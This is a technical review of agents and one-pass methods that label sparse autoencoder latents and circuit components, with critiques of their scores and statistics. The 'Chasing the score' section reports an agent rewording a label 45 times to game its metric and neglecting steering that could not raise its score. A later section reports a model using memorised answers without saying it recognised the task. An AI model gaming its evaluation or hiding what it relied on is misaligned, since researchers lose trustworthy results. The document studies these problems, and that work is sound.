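| Positive | Should activate the latent | "A tabby sat on the wall" |
| Negative | Should leave it inactive | "The puppy slept" |
| Contrastive pair | Changes only the element in question | "The vet weighed the kitten" and "The vet weighed the puppy" |
| Break test | Tries to falsify the label with an awkward case | "The doctor ordered a CAT scan" |

In one run, the top examples suggested that the latent responds to the word "video". The agent wrote sentences about music videos as negatives and found that the latent responds to recorded evidence, not to videos in general.

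To study how a latent affects the model's output, the agent can list the tokens the latent promotes or steer the latent while the model writes. The effect of steering depends on its strength, so the tool searches for a suitable value by measuring how much steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities. The best strength was usually about 2 or 3, and higher values produced gibberish.

The agent can also submit a draft label for scoring and revise it. It saves observations to a memory and looks them up before writing the final label. Parkhamchuk and Payne added the memory because the agent would discover something useful early in a run, then leave it out of the label in favour of its latest findings. Looking up the saved observations consistently improved the labels.

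### Results on 27 latents

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the labels for both the agent and Delphi, and also did the scoring. Interpretability researchers wrote a third set of labels, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Score | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0 | 80.9 | 85.1 |
| Fuzzing | 58.9 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
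| Embedding | 85.9 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Average of the three | 67.6 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| Number of latents with the best label | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The post's opening summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. This exaggerates the gap because the 58% is the experts' detection score, while the other two figures are averages of all three scores. The experts' average is 67.6%, and they nearly matched the automatic methods on embedding.

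The difference between the agent and Delphi may well be noise. Suppose each method's scores vary from latent to latent with a standard deviation of 10 points. The scores of the two methods have a correlation of 0.81, so the differences between them would have a standard deviation of

10 × √(2 × (1 − 0.81)) ≈ 6 points

and the average difference over 27 latents would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The observed difference is 2.2.

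Parkhamchuk and Payne also grouped the latents by token concentration, the share of a latent's total activation that falls on its most common token. Concentration is near 1 for a latent that activates almost only on "cat" and near 0 for one that activates on many different words. The last column gives the average of each latent's best score.

| Token concentration | Latents | Human experts | Agent | Delphi | Best label |
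|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 70.0 | 91.6 | 89.5 | 91.6 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 70.2 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 79.0 |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 59.5 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 76.7 |

The agent did best on the most concentrated latents, where its average equalled the best available. Every method's scores fell as activations spread over more tokens. The table doesn't support Parkhamchuk and Payne's claim that the gap between methods also grows. The experts trailed the best label by 21.6 points in the first row and 17.2 in the last, and the agent and Delphi stayed within about 4 points of each other throughout.

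### The "so far" latent

Delphi labelled one latent "so far", and this label had a detection score of 97.5%. The human label was more complete but scored 59%. It said that the latent activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date".

Most of the longer label's shortfall probably comes from Claude Haiku 4.5 misapplying it. A reader who applied either label correctly would accept every passage containing "so far", and the answers would differ only for passages with "thus far" or "to date". Those passages must be rare in the test, since the short label scored 97.5% without mentioning either phrase, so the longer label should have scored close to that. Even with a perfect scoring model, the extra phrases could have added at most 2.5 points.

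Another human label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, worked well when the researchers tested it by hand, but it scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, well below the 50% expected from guessing. For the latent that anticipates words related to applications, the human label described this effect and scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the inputs. Parkhamchuk and Payne count Delphi's label as wrong, but it predicts fairly well when the latent activates, so it may be more accurate to call it incomplete.

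They attribute the low human scores to the range of activations the experts tried to cover. A latent's top examples often look clean, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and much noisier. A label that covers them needs qualifications, and the scoring model has trouble turning a qualified label into a yes or no for each passage.

### Chasing the score

The agent could see its score during a run and came to spend most of its time trying to raise it. On the latent with the nonstandard grammatical words, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories. It then reworded the label 45 times to try to improve the score by 2%, without investigating the latent further.

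The same incentive explains why the agent neglected steering. About 15% of the latents that Parkhamchuk and Payne looked at are best described by their outputs, and the steering tool was meant to identify them. But detection and fuzzing only test whether a label predicts activations, so nothing the agent learned from steering could raise its score much. The researchers faced similar pressure. As they revised the agent's instructions over several versions, its labels became more like Delphi's, because those labels scored well.

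In several runs, the agent found a correct label partway through, kept refining it, and finished with a worse one. It also sometimes refined a bad hypothesis when it should have started again. The runs were 60,000 to 350,000 tokens long, and the agent tended to lose track of early findings.

A simple script avoided these problems and beat both the agent and Delphi. It tried several labelling strategies on each latent and kept the label with the highest score. Part of its lead is to be expected from choosing by score. If a script writes five equally good labels, and their measured scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. If the final grading reused the passages on which the script chose its labels, some of its lead would come from this overestimate. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that everything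 they tried drifted towards gaming the score.

The agent's labels had advantages that the scores did not reflect. They were usually shorter and easier to read than Delphi's. For one latent, Delphi named the preposition "on", while the agent correctly identified words related to television. Such examples come from runs on latents where Delphi was known to have failed, so they show that the agent can repair bad labels but not how often it makes good ones worse. When the agent was wrong, its labels tended to be too specific, whereas Delphi's tended to be vague.

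### A weak agent or a poor score

The agent's mistakes, forgetting early results and refining a bad hypothesis, would probably be less common with a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports gains over one-pass labels on Gemma 2 models, using a mixture of scores and an agent that tests competing hypotheses. But a stronger model would still have the same incentive to ignore steering, and might be better at gaming the score.

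Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores have a ceiling and that all three methods are near it, and they treat the experts' poor results as weak evidence for this. However, low scores for careful labels show that the scoring penalises them, which is a different problem from a ceiling. The script's success shows that higher scores were possible. In the table above, taking the best available label for each latent also gives a higher average, 85.5% compared with 83.8% for Delphi. The room for improvement was small, and a label could achieve all of it without being any more informative.

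The "so far" latent is the best evidence that the problem lay in the score, because the better label is known and it scored far below the other. This is still one example from a small study, and a stronger scoring model might handle qualified labels.

### Autoencoders against random baselines

Parkhamchuk and Payne also suspect that many latents have no accurate one-sentence description, because of feature splitting, absorption and polysemanticity. If so, no amount of experimenting would help to label those latents. One way to study this is to label latents that should have little meaning and see whether their labels score any worse.

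In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the larger models, the fuzzing scores for trained and random networks were similar. As a control, the team gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

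A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but it still represents each token consistently. An autoencoder can therefore find latents that each activate on one token, and these are easy to label. Heap and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how widely each latent's activation spreads across tokens. Activation stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens in the random networks but spread out in the later layers of the trained ones. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's study, the most concentrated latents also got the highest scores from both automatic methods. A high average score may therefore partly reflect how many simple latents a dictionary contains.

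Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. They tried three versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents have fixed random directions, and only the rest of the autoencoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can change, but have to stay close to their random starting points.
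- **Frozen encoder:** a fixed random projection determines when each latent activates.

GPT-4o mini labelled 200 latents from each dictionary, using up to 15 top examples per latent. It then used each label to judge 50 activating and 50 random passages. The labels were right 87% of the time for the baselines and 90% for fully trained autoencoders. On artificial data with known features, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features, so accurate reconstruction also did not guarantee that they had found the true features.

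With a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, the encoder still learns when to activate each latent, so a label for the inputs that activate it can be correct. The 87% therefore does not mean that random latents are as meaningful as trained ones. Freezing the encoder prevents this learning, and in one design only about 30% of the frozen-encoder latents scored above 0.7. The test also used random negatives, which rarely reveal that a label is too broad.

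A difference of three points may still be real. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, computed a similar score five times on the same Gemma 2 2B dictionary with different random seeds, and calculated that two single runs must differ by about 1.6 points for the difference to be reliable. But the score could not reliably distinguish the differences between four variants of one autoencoder design from training noise, so a score like this may also be unable to distinguish between two good labelling methods.

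In their November 2026 revision, Korznikov and colleagues write that they are criticizing how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not rejecting the approach itself. The ICML abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* likewise concludes that current measures can't establish that latents are meaningful.

Two studies from later in 2026 found clearer differences between learned and random directions. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compares the labels of latents and random directions that help predict facts about clinical trials. On one task, 46% of the latents' labels and 20% of the random directions' labels passed a standard check, while 25% and 4% passed a harder one. For predicting a trial's sample size, 38% of the latents' labels and 16% of the random directions' labels passed the standard check, while 16% and 7% passed the harder one. The random directions are a weaker baseline than those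 of Korznikov and colleagues, because about half of them are active on any given token.

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, compared a trained dictionary with a random one of the same width and sparsity. Each task was to match equivalent items written in different systems, such as a theorem in two proof languages, by comparing which latents they activate. The trained dictionary scored higher on every task, with 0.898 out of 1 on one pair of proof languages against 0.349 for the random dictionary. This is good evidence that learned latents carry useful information, but the comparison does not test whether anyone can describe them.

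Some latents may be less worth describing than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. Many latents appeared in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group appeared in almost none. Removing the unstable latents had little effect on the model's predictions. Their labels tended to describe surface patterns, and 38.9% contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable latents. The unstable latents also had lower detection scores. An agent could save effort by skipping them, but finding them requires training the autoencoder several times.

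Output labels are also hard to write because a latent's effect on the output can vary with context, which may have made the steering tool less useful. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B in many different contexts and compared the changes in the model's next-token scores. The changes rarely pointed in one consistent direction. This is expected for latents involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt, because the word is different each time. Such a latent should be labelled with an operation ("copies the word that followed last time"), which an agent could discover only by steering in several well-chosen prompts. Latents linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more regular effects, but usually in several directions.

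Together, these studies support the claim that common label scores are too lenient more strongly than the claim that most latents have no clean meaning. Some latents do seem to have no clean meaning, but an average over 27 latents cannot show how many.

### Why SAGE gained and this agent did not

SAGE's gain is compatible with this tie because the two studies used different scores. Most of SAGE's improvement was in generative accuracy, which tends to be higher for narrow labels. Broad labels can still do well on detection and fuzzing with random negatives, so an agent that narrows a label can raise its generative accuracy a lot without improving either of those scores. SAGE's average gain in predictive accuracy, which is closer to Delphi's scores, was only 0.07.

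SAGE also ran on GPT-5, a much stronger model than the other agent's Claude Haiku 4.5. And Delphi may have been harder to beat than SAGE's baseline, which saw only ten top examples per latent. Separating these explanations would require running both agents on the same latents and grading their descriptions with both sets of scores.

### Agents on circuit components

An agent also tied with a one-pass method on a related task in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026). The team, which includes Rott Shaham of MAIA, asked an agent to work out what each component does in six circuits that researchers had already analysed. A circuit is a group of components in a language model that together carry out a particular task. Most of the components are attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

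| Task | Model | Components | Groups in the published analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect objects | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater than | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

In the indirect-object task, the model has to continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In entity tracking, it reads which object is in which box and has to recall what one box contains.

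The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. In each round it interpreted the latest results, stated three to five hypotheses, and chose new experiments. It could see which tokens a head attends to, project intermediate activations onto the vocabulary, or replace a component's output with its output on a different prompt. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped components with similar functions.

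The one-pass version received the results of the same kinds of experiment on ten fixed prompts and wrote its description immediately. This comparison is fairer than most because the two methods differ only in the agent's freedom to choose its next experiment. GPT-5 judged which of the published descriptions each answer matched. Both methods did fairly well, and neither was consistently better. Claude Opus 4.1 is much more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5, so a weak model is a less convincing explanation for this tie.

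The published analyses were not always reliable. One described a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this correctly would lose marks for disagreeing with the published answer. The grading also ignored how each method reached its answer, so the agent received no credit for writing new prompts to test whether its hypotheses held more generally, for instance by replacing people with companies.

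### Memorised answers

Claude may also have learned some of the answers during training. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, without any experiments, it listed the individual heads and their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. For entity tracking, Claude could guess a mechanism similar to the published one. Any such recall was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms.

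To find out how much memory mattered, the team corrupted the experimental results before Claude saw them:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy changed little at lower values of α but dropped substantially for both methods when α exceeded 0.7. If Claude were reciting from memory, its accuracy should hardly depend on α, so Claude was using the results at least in part. At lower values, Claude might have been relying on memory or might have seen the real pattern through the noise.

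Memorisation is less of a danger in labelling latents, because labels are usually scored against measured activations rather than a published answer.

### Grading by interchangeable components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where each head attends (KQ), and separately the weights that determine what it passes on (OV). The distance between two heads is

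distance = ½ (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap. A good grouping puts heads at a short distance from each other in the same group. The silhouette score measures this for each head as

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, s is 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The average scores were:

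| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both methods beat random grouping on every task, but neither beat the other overall. The agent did better on the two indirect-object circuits and slightly worse on the other three tasks. Results varied a lot between runs. For acronyms, the best run of each method reached 0.30, well above the published groups. Since the test doesn't require a known answer, a researcher could run either method several times and keep the most coherent grouping.

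On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores also agreed better with the published groupings. On the fifth, the Pythia-160M circuit, there was almost no relationship. The test scores only the grouping, so a method could put the right heads together, describe their function wrongly, and still get a perfect score.

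## Refinement on hard latents and larger samples, 2026

Parkhamchuk and Payne suspected that many latents have no accurate one-sentence description. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026) suggest that some of these latents only look uninterpretable because people and language models usually get one attempt to describe them.

### More than one attempt

The agents propose an explanation of a latent, run targeted experiments on new text, read the activations and revise the explanation. On difficult latents, this gave 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than current automatic methods. The abstract doesn't specify whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. From a hypothetical baseline of 70%, accuracy would rise to 75.4% if the gain is relative and 77.7% if it is in percentage points.

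The meaning of the gain also depends on how one picks the difficult latents. If a latent counts as difficult because its one-pass label scored badly, some of the low scores will just be bad luck. Suppose the true accuracy of one-pass labels varies between latents with a standard deviation of 8 points, and each measurement has a random error of 6 points. A label that measures 15 points below average is then, on average, really

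15 × 8² / (8² + 6²) = 9.6 points

below it. Scoring the same label again on fresh passages would raise its accuracy by 5.4 points without any refinement. A fair comparison therefore has to score the old labels again along with the new ones.

The agents also explained some latents that the researchers could not interpret at first. One activates on tokens that represent conceptual parallelism. A hypothetical example is "The heart is a pump, and the kidney is a filter". Such passages can be about anything, but they share a relation between two parts of the text, which is easy to miss in a list of top examples. An agent could test this explanation by changing the ending to "and the kidney hurts", which keeps the topic but removes the parallel.

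These cases are good evidence that a seemingly opaque latent can have a describable meaning. They led Maher and colleagues to raise their estimate of how many latents people can understand, but a few successes aren't enough to tell how large that number is. As with SAGE, it is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the experiments and how much from trying again.

A unit can also be hard to describe because it has several meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) addresses this for neurons by splitting the label before refining it. One agent writes a deliberately broad description from the top examples, another breaks it into separate conditions, and a third groups the similar ones. A fourth agent then rewrites the label for each group, using the earlier versions and their scores for predicting activations. Rewriting raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in all twelve layers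 tested, across three models, and the gains levelled off after about five rounds. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had about five meanings each, compared with two or three in the other two models. The main comparison is with the same system without rewriting, so it shows the value of feedback rather than an advantage over other labelling methods. The fourth agent is also evaluated on the same kind of score it tries to maximise, and it doesn't design new experiments.

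### How InterpAgent tests a label

*Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026) describes a test of refinement on up to 1,600 latents per labelling model, many more than in earlier tests. The system, InterpAgent, consists of FeatureFinder, which searches for latents on a requested subject, and FeatureExplainer, which labels them.

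FeatureExplainer starts with one or more candidate labels, which can come from top examples, another labelling method or the user. For each candidate, it writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 matched controls that should not. It then computes seven metrics. Four share their names with Delphi's scores (detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding), and the other three are:

| Metric | What it measures |
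|---|---|
| Judge | A model's overall rating of how well the label fits the top examples |
| p-value | How likely a gap in activation at least this large would be if the two groups of texts did not really differ |
| Cohen's d | The size of that gap, relative to the variation within each group |

For the surprisal metric, a model rates each passage from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the label. The metric then compares the ratings of activating passages with those of the others, so it doesn't measure surprisal, despite its name.

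More seriously, the fuzzing metric can reward vague labels, the kind that Delphi's version of fuzzing was meant to catch. As the paper defines the metric, software marks one or two random tokens in each activating passage, and the score is the share of passages in which the model accepts the marked tokens as responsible for the activation. But random tokens usually aren't the ones that activate the latent. If the software marks one random word in "The vet weighed the kitten", a model that applies the label "words for cats" correctly will accept it only one time in five. With the vaguer label "texts about cats", the model might accept any word.

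The p-value and Cohen's d also measure nearly the same thing. For two groups of n texts each, the statistic that determines the p-value is

t = d × √(n/2)

so the label with the larger d almost always has the smaller p-value too. In effect, the system counts this gap twice.

Because the metrics use different scales, FeatureExplainer ranks the candidates on each one and averages the ranks:

average rank = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₇) / 7

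The system selects the label with the lowest average rank across the metrics. It also filters out any label that another label matches or beats on every metric. Averaging ranks discards the size of each difference, so a lead of 0.01 on one metric can cancel a deficit of 0.5 on another.

The agent then looks at the weakest metrics and writes new labels to address them. Poor detection, for example, suggests that a label is too broad. New labels must differ from earlier ones in both meaning and structure. The loop runs for a fixed number of rounds, such as five, but stops early if the same label stays on top in consecutive rounds, its average rank improves by less than 0.5, and new controls reveal no further false positives.

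### The informal-French latent

One latent in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B had a one-pass label about expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly in technology and troubleshooting. The label missed that the text was in French. The table shows what happened over four revisions, with the labels shortened:

| Version | Label | Detection | Fuzzing | Cohen's d | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
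| One-pass | Knowledge and understanding, mainly of technology | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.07 |
| Revision 1 | Colloquial French in informal talk about technology | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Revision 2 | Informal French, mainly about technology and online communication | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Revision 3 | Informal French about technology and troubleshooting | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.72 | 3.50 |
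| Revision 4 | Informal French about technology, with pragmatic usage | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.39 | 3.21 |

The first revision made a substantive correction, and later ones mostly changed the wording. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando show the French pattern in the latent's top examples, so a more careful one-pass labeller could probably have noticed it without experiments.

The later scores mainly show how noisy the metrics are. Revisions 2 and 3 describe nearly the same pattern, but Cohen's d was 2.53 for one and −0.72 for the other. The negative value means the texts meant to activate the latent activated it less than the controls did. Since the labels are so similar, the difference probably comes from the test texts written for each.

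Revision 2 also ranks first only because of the faulty fuzzing metric. Without that metric, revisions 1 and 2 tie exactly, with an average rank of 2.08.

All four revisions kept the reference to technology. Testing the latent on informal French about cooking and formal French about computers would show whether it responds to the language, the style or the topic. The trigger may be simpler, since Marin-Llobet and Ferrando expect early layers to capture surface features of tokens.

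### One label against four

In the main experiment, a language model wrote a one-pass label for each latent and then revised it up to four times. FeatureExplainer ranked all the versions. A refined label came first for 63.5% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that refinement consistently beats one-pass labelling.

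But each one-pass label was competing with four refined ones. If all five were interchangeable, each would come first for 20% of latents, and one of the refined labels would come first for

4 × 20% = 80%

even if refinement had no effect. The full results give the percentage of latents for which each version came first:

| Labelling model | Layer | Latents | One-pass | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
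|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |

With Claude, a refined label won for 50 of the 60 latents, and chance alone would give 48. The standard error is

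√(0.8 × 0.2 / 60) = 0.052

or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. With interchangeable labels, a result at least as good as Claude's would occur about one time in three. With Gemini, refined labels won for 238 of 300 latents, against 240 expected by chance.

GPT-4o mini did worse than chance. In layer 13, its one-pass label ranked first almost twice as often as the expected 20%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. This suggests that its revisions were usually no better than its first label and often worse.

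However, 80% is the right comparison only if the five labels are equally likely to win. If the four revisions are close paraphrases, they may all do well or badly together. In the extreme case, the four revisions are identical and get identical scores, so the contest is between two labels and the chance rate is 50%. These results could therefore hide a real improvement with Claude or Gemini, and could make GPT-4o mini's revisions look worse than they are. Near-synonyms got very different scores on the French latent, so the extreme case is unlikely, but the win rates alone aren't enough to determine the right chance rate.

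The results better support the narrower claim that stronger models gain more from revising their own labels. In layer 17, GPT-4o mini's first label won 17 percentage points more often than Claude's, with a margin of error of about 13. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also say that the improvement tends to appear in the first one or two rounds, but only Gemini fits this pattern. For Claude and GPT-4o mini, the last two revisions won more often than the first two.

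The agent revises a label to improve its weakest metrics, and the same seven metrics determine the final ranking. This encourages the score chasing described in *Automating interpretability with agents*. Even a clear win would need confirmation from a score the agent never saw, on passages it had not used.

A simple test would directly compare the one-pass label with the agent's single final label, so that the chance rate is 50%. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include randomised baselines, which suggests another test in which the same model could rewrite its label four times without seeing new activations. If these rewrites won as often as the refined labels, the experiments would have added nothing measurable.

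Refinement corrected the French label, and SAGE also corrected individual labels. However, the win rates don't show that such corrections are common enough or large enough to improve the average label.

### Several meanings, or weak evidence

FeatureExplainer flags a latent as polysemantic when at least two labels have good enough ranks and coherence scores, a judge model classifies their meanings as distinct, and neither label matches or beats the other on every metric. It then reports all the competing labels.

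This happened with a latent in layer 4. The top label was "coding snippets and equations", with an average rank of 2.29, followed by the one-pass label about medical research, at 2.57. Labels about pharmacology and geometry came next. The refinement loop produced no label that outranked the one-pass label, but so little evidence separates the labels that reporting several is more honest than choosing one.

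Two labels can also tie because the tests are too weak to show which is wrong. Both leading labels had perfect detection scores for this latent. If some passages activated it because of code and others because of medicine, each label should have missed the other's passages. The perfect scores suggest that the detection test used different passages for the two labels, that the passages fitted both, or that the scoring model applied the labels loosely. Showing that the latent is polysemantic would require evidence that it activates both on code without medical content and on medical text without code.

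Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute most of the cases where a one-pass label remains the best to the latent being polysemantic or poorly defined. That probably can't explain the differences between labeling models. In layer 17, the one-pass label was best for 34% of latents with GPT-4o mini and about 20% with Gemini, but the share of polysemantic latents in a layer doesn't depend on which model writes the labels.

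### Searching for latents by subject

FeatureFinder is for someone who wants latents on a subject and doesn't know where to look. The user asks for latents related to Spanish, for example, and provides groups of prompts in Spanish and other languages. The search has five steps:

1. Software runs the prompts through the model and records how strongly each latent activates on each prompt.
2. It links each prompt to the 15 with the most similar activations and looks for clusters in the resulting network.
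3. For each latent, it tests whether activations are higher in one group than in the others, correcting for the large number of latents tested.
4. It discards latents for which the difference is statistically reliable but small.
5. A language model screens the remaining candidates for relevance and specificity.

With 500 prompts in each of 20 languages, the clusters matched the languages better than clusters from two standard methods did. Agreement was 0.315, compared with 0.130 and 0.118, on a scale where chance gives about 0 and a perfect match gives 1. In a smaller test with 200 prompts in each of 17 languages, agreement never exceeded 0.031, and the default settings produced 271 clusters. The clustering seems to need a lot of data, though this matters less when the user has already sorted the prompts into groups.

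Across five language families, FeatureFinder's statistical steps returned 8,353 candidate latents, and the language model kept 69 of them, or less than 1%. These 69 activated more strongly on prompts from their own family than on random controls. But FeatureFinder had selected them for this kind of difference, so the result is strong evidence only if the prompts were new. The same search found 13 latents for mathematics, Python code and harmful content across three layers.

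A test on neurons with known functions is more convincing. It used a small model whose training had forced most connections to zero, which makes individual neurons easier to interpret. By hand, researchers had already identified four neurons that help the model close quoted strings in Python. FeatureFinder recovered two of them from the layer's 4,096 neurons in under two minutes, compared with about a day for the manual analysis.

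One of the neurons FeatureFinder missed responds to both single and double quotation marks, so its activations did not distinguish the groups of prompts. FeatureFinder searches by contrast, so it can only find latents that differ between groups the user thought to compare. A latent that activates equally on Spanish and French would be hard to find by comparing the two languages, even if it represents something important that they share.

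InterpAgent can also steer a latent to check its effect on the model's output. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando amplified a latent for Spanish language and culture, Gemma continued "Hello, my name is" with "Carlos" and the University of Costa Rica instead of "Michael" and the University of Iowa. The instruction-tuned version, asked to recommend a country for a holiday, changed its answer from Italy to "España". Steering also suggested that a latent found by FeatureFinder contributes to the model's refusal of one kind of harmful request.

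However, steering is optional and by default doesn't count towards the ranking, so a label that described only the Spanish latent's inputs would rank as high as one that also described what the latent makes the model write.

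## DAFI: an agent that also steers the latent, September 2026

Liu and colleagues published DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation) in September 2026. Unlike SAGE and InterpAgent, DAFI steers every latent it labels and scores the label on both inputs and outputs. It also has to explain how the inputs and outputs are connected.

### A label in three parts

The input part of a DAFI label describes what activates the latent. The output part describes what the model becomes more likely to write when the latent is amplified, and the functional part links the two. For the invented cat latent, the three parts might be "words for cats", "affectionate words" and "mentions of cats make the model more likely to write affectionate descriptions".

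Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found that a label written from both kinds of evidence beats a label written from either alone. But a single mixed label can make it unclear which words describe the cause and which describe the effect. Splitting the label into parts also lets the agent see which part failed and needs repair.

### The Input score, with an example

To test the input part, a language model reads it and writes some prompts that should activate the latent and some near misses that should not. The score combines two shares:

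Act = share of the matching prompts with an activation above τ

Bnd = share of the near misses with an activation of τ or below

Input score = 2 × Act × Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

DAFI recalculates the threshold τ for each label. The formula is a harmonic mean of two shares, so a high value on one can't make up for a very low value on the other. A label needs at least 0.8 on both to pass.

Here is how three labels for the cat latent might do with five prompts of each kind:

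| Label | Matching prompts that activate it | Near misses that don't | Act | Bnd | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 1 of 5 (the only one about a cat) | 5 of 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| "kittens" | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 ("cat" and "tabby" activate it) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| "words for cats" | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 ("CAT scan" activates it) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.89 |

Only the last label passes. The broad label fails because most animals don't activate the latent, and the narrow one fails because some of its near misses do. "Kittens" would have received a perfect score on SAGE's generative accuracy, so this is a better test of whether a label has the right breadth.

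It can still miss a second meaning. If the latent labeled "words for cats" also fired on the names of months, the near misses would probably all be about other animals, so the label would score just as well.

### The Output and Functional scores

To test the output part, software amplifies the latent in texts that already activate it, by default at the token where it is most active. It records how much each vocabulary token's logit changes, and keeps the 30 largest rises and the 30 largest falls. A judge model then marks the tokens that fit the label:

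coverage = (sum of the rises that fit) / (sum of all the rises)

penalty = (sum of the falls that fit) / (sum of all the rises)

Output score = coverage − penalty

The pass mark is 0.5. Suppose amplifying the cat latent raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 3, "cuddle" by 1 and "whiskers" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 3. The label "affectionate words" covers 7 of the 8 points of increase and none of the decrease, so it scores 7/8, or 0.88, and passes. The label "adjectives" covers "cute" and "lovely" but also "fierce", so it scores 6/8 − 3/8, or 0.38, and fails.

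Liu and colleagues added the penalty because their first version rewarded only coverage, so vague labels scored well because they covered everything. The penalty works only when some of the suppressed tokens fit the vague label.

For the functional part, a judge model reads all three parts and the evidence and gives a score from 1 (no supported relation) to 5 (a specific, strongly supported relation). A label needs at least a 4 to pass. If a latent's inputs and outputs are unrelated, a label that correctly describes them as unrelated can't pass, so the score partly measures the latent instead of the label.

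### How the agent repairs a label

DAFI drafts all three parts, scores them, and then revises them for up to ten rounds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does the writing and most of the judging. The failing score determines which repairs it considers:

| Problem | Usual repair |
|---|---|
| Low Act | Narrow the label to the tokens that activated the latent, and write new matching prompts |
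| Low Bnd | Add explicit exclusions, and write harder near misses |
| Low Output score | Examine more of the changed tokens, steer on different prompts, or change the label's scope |
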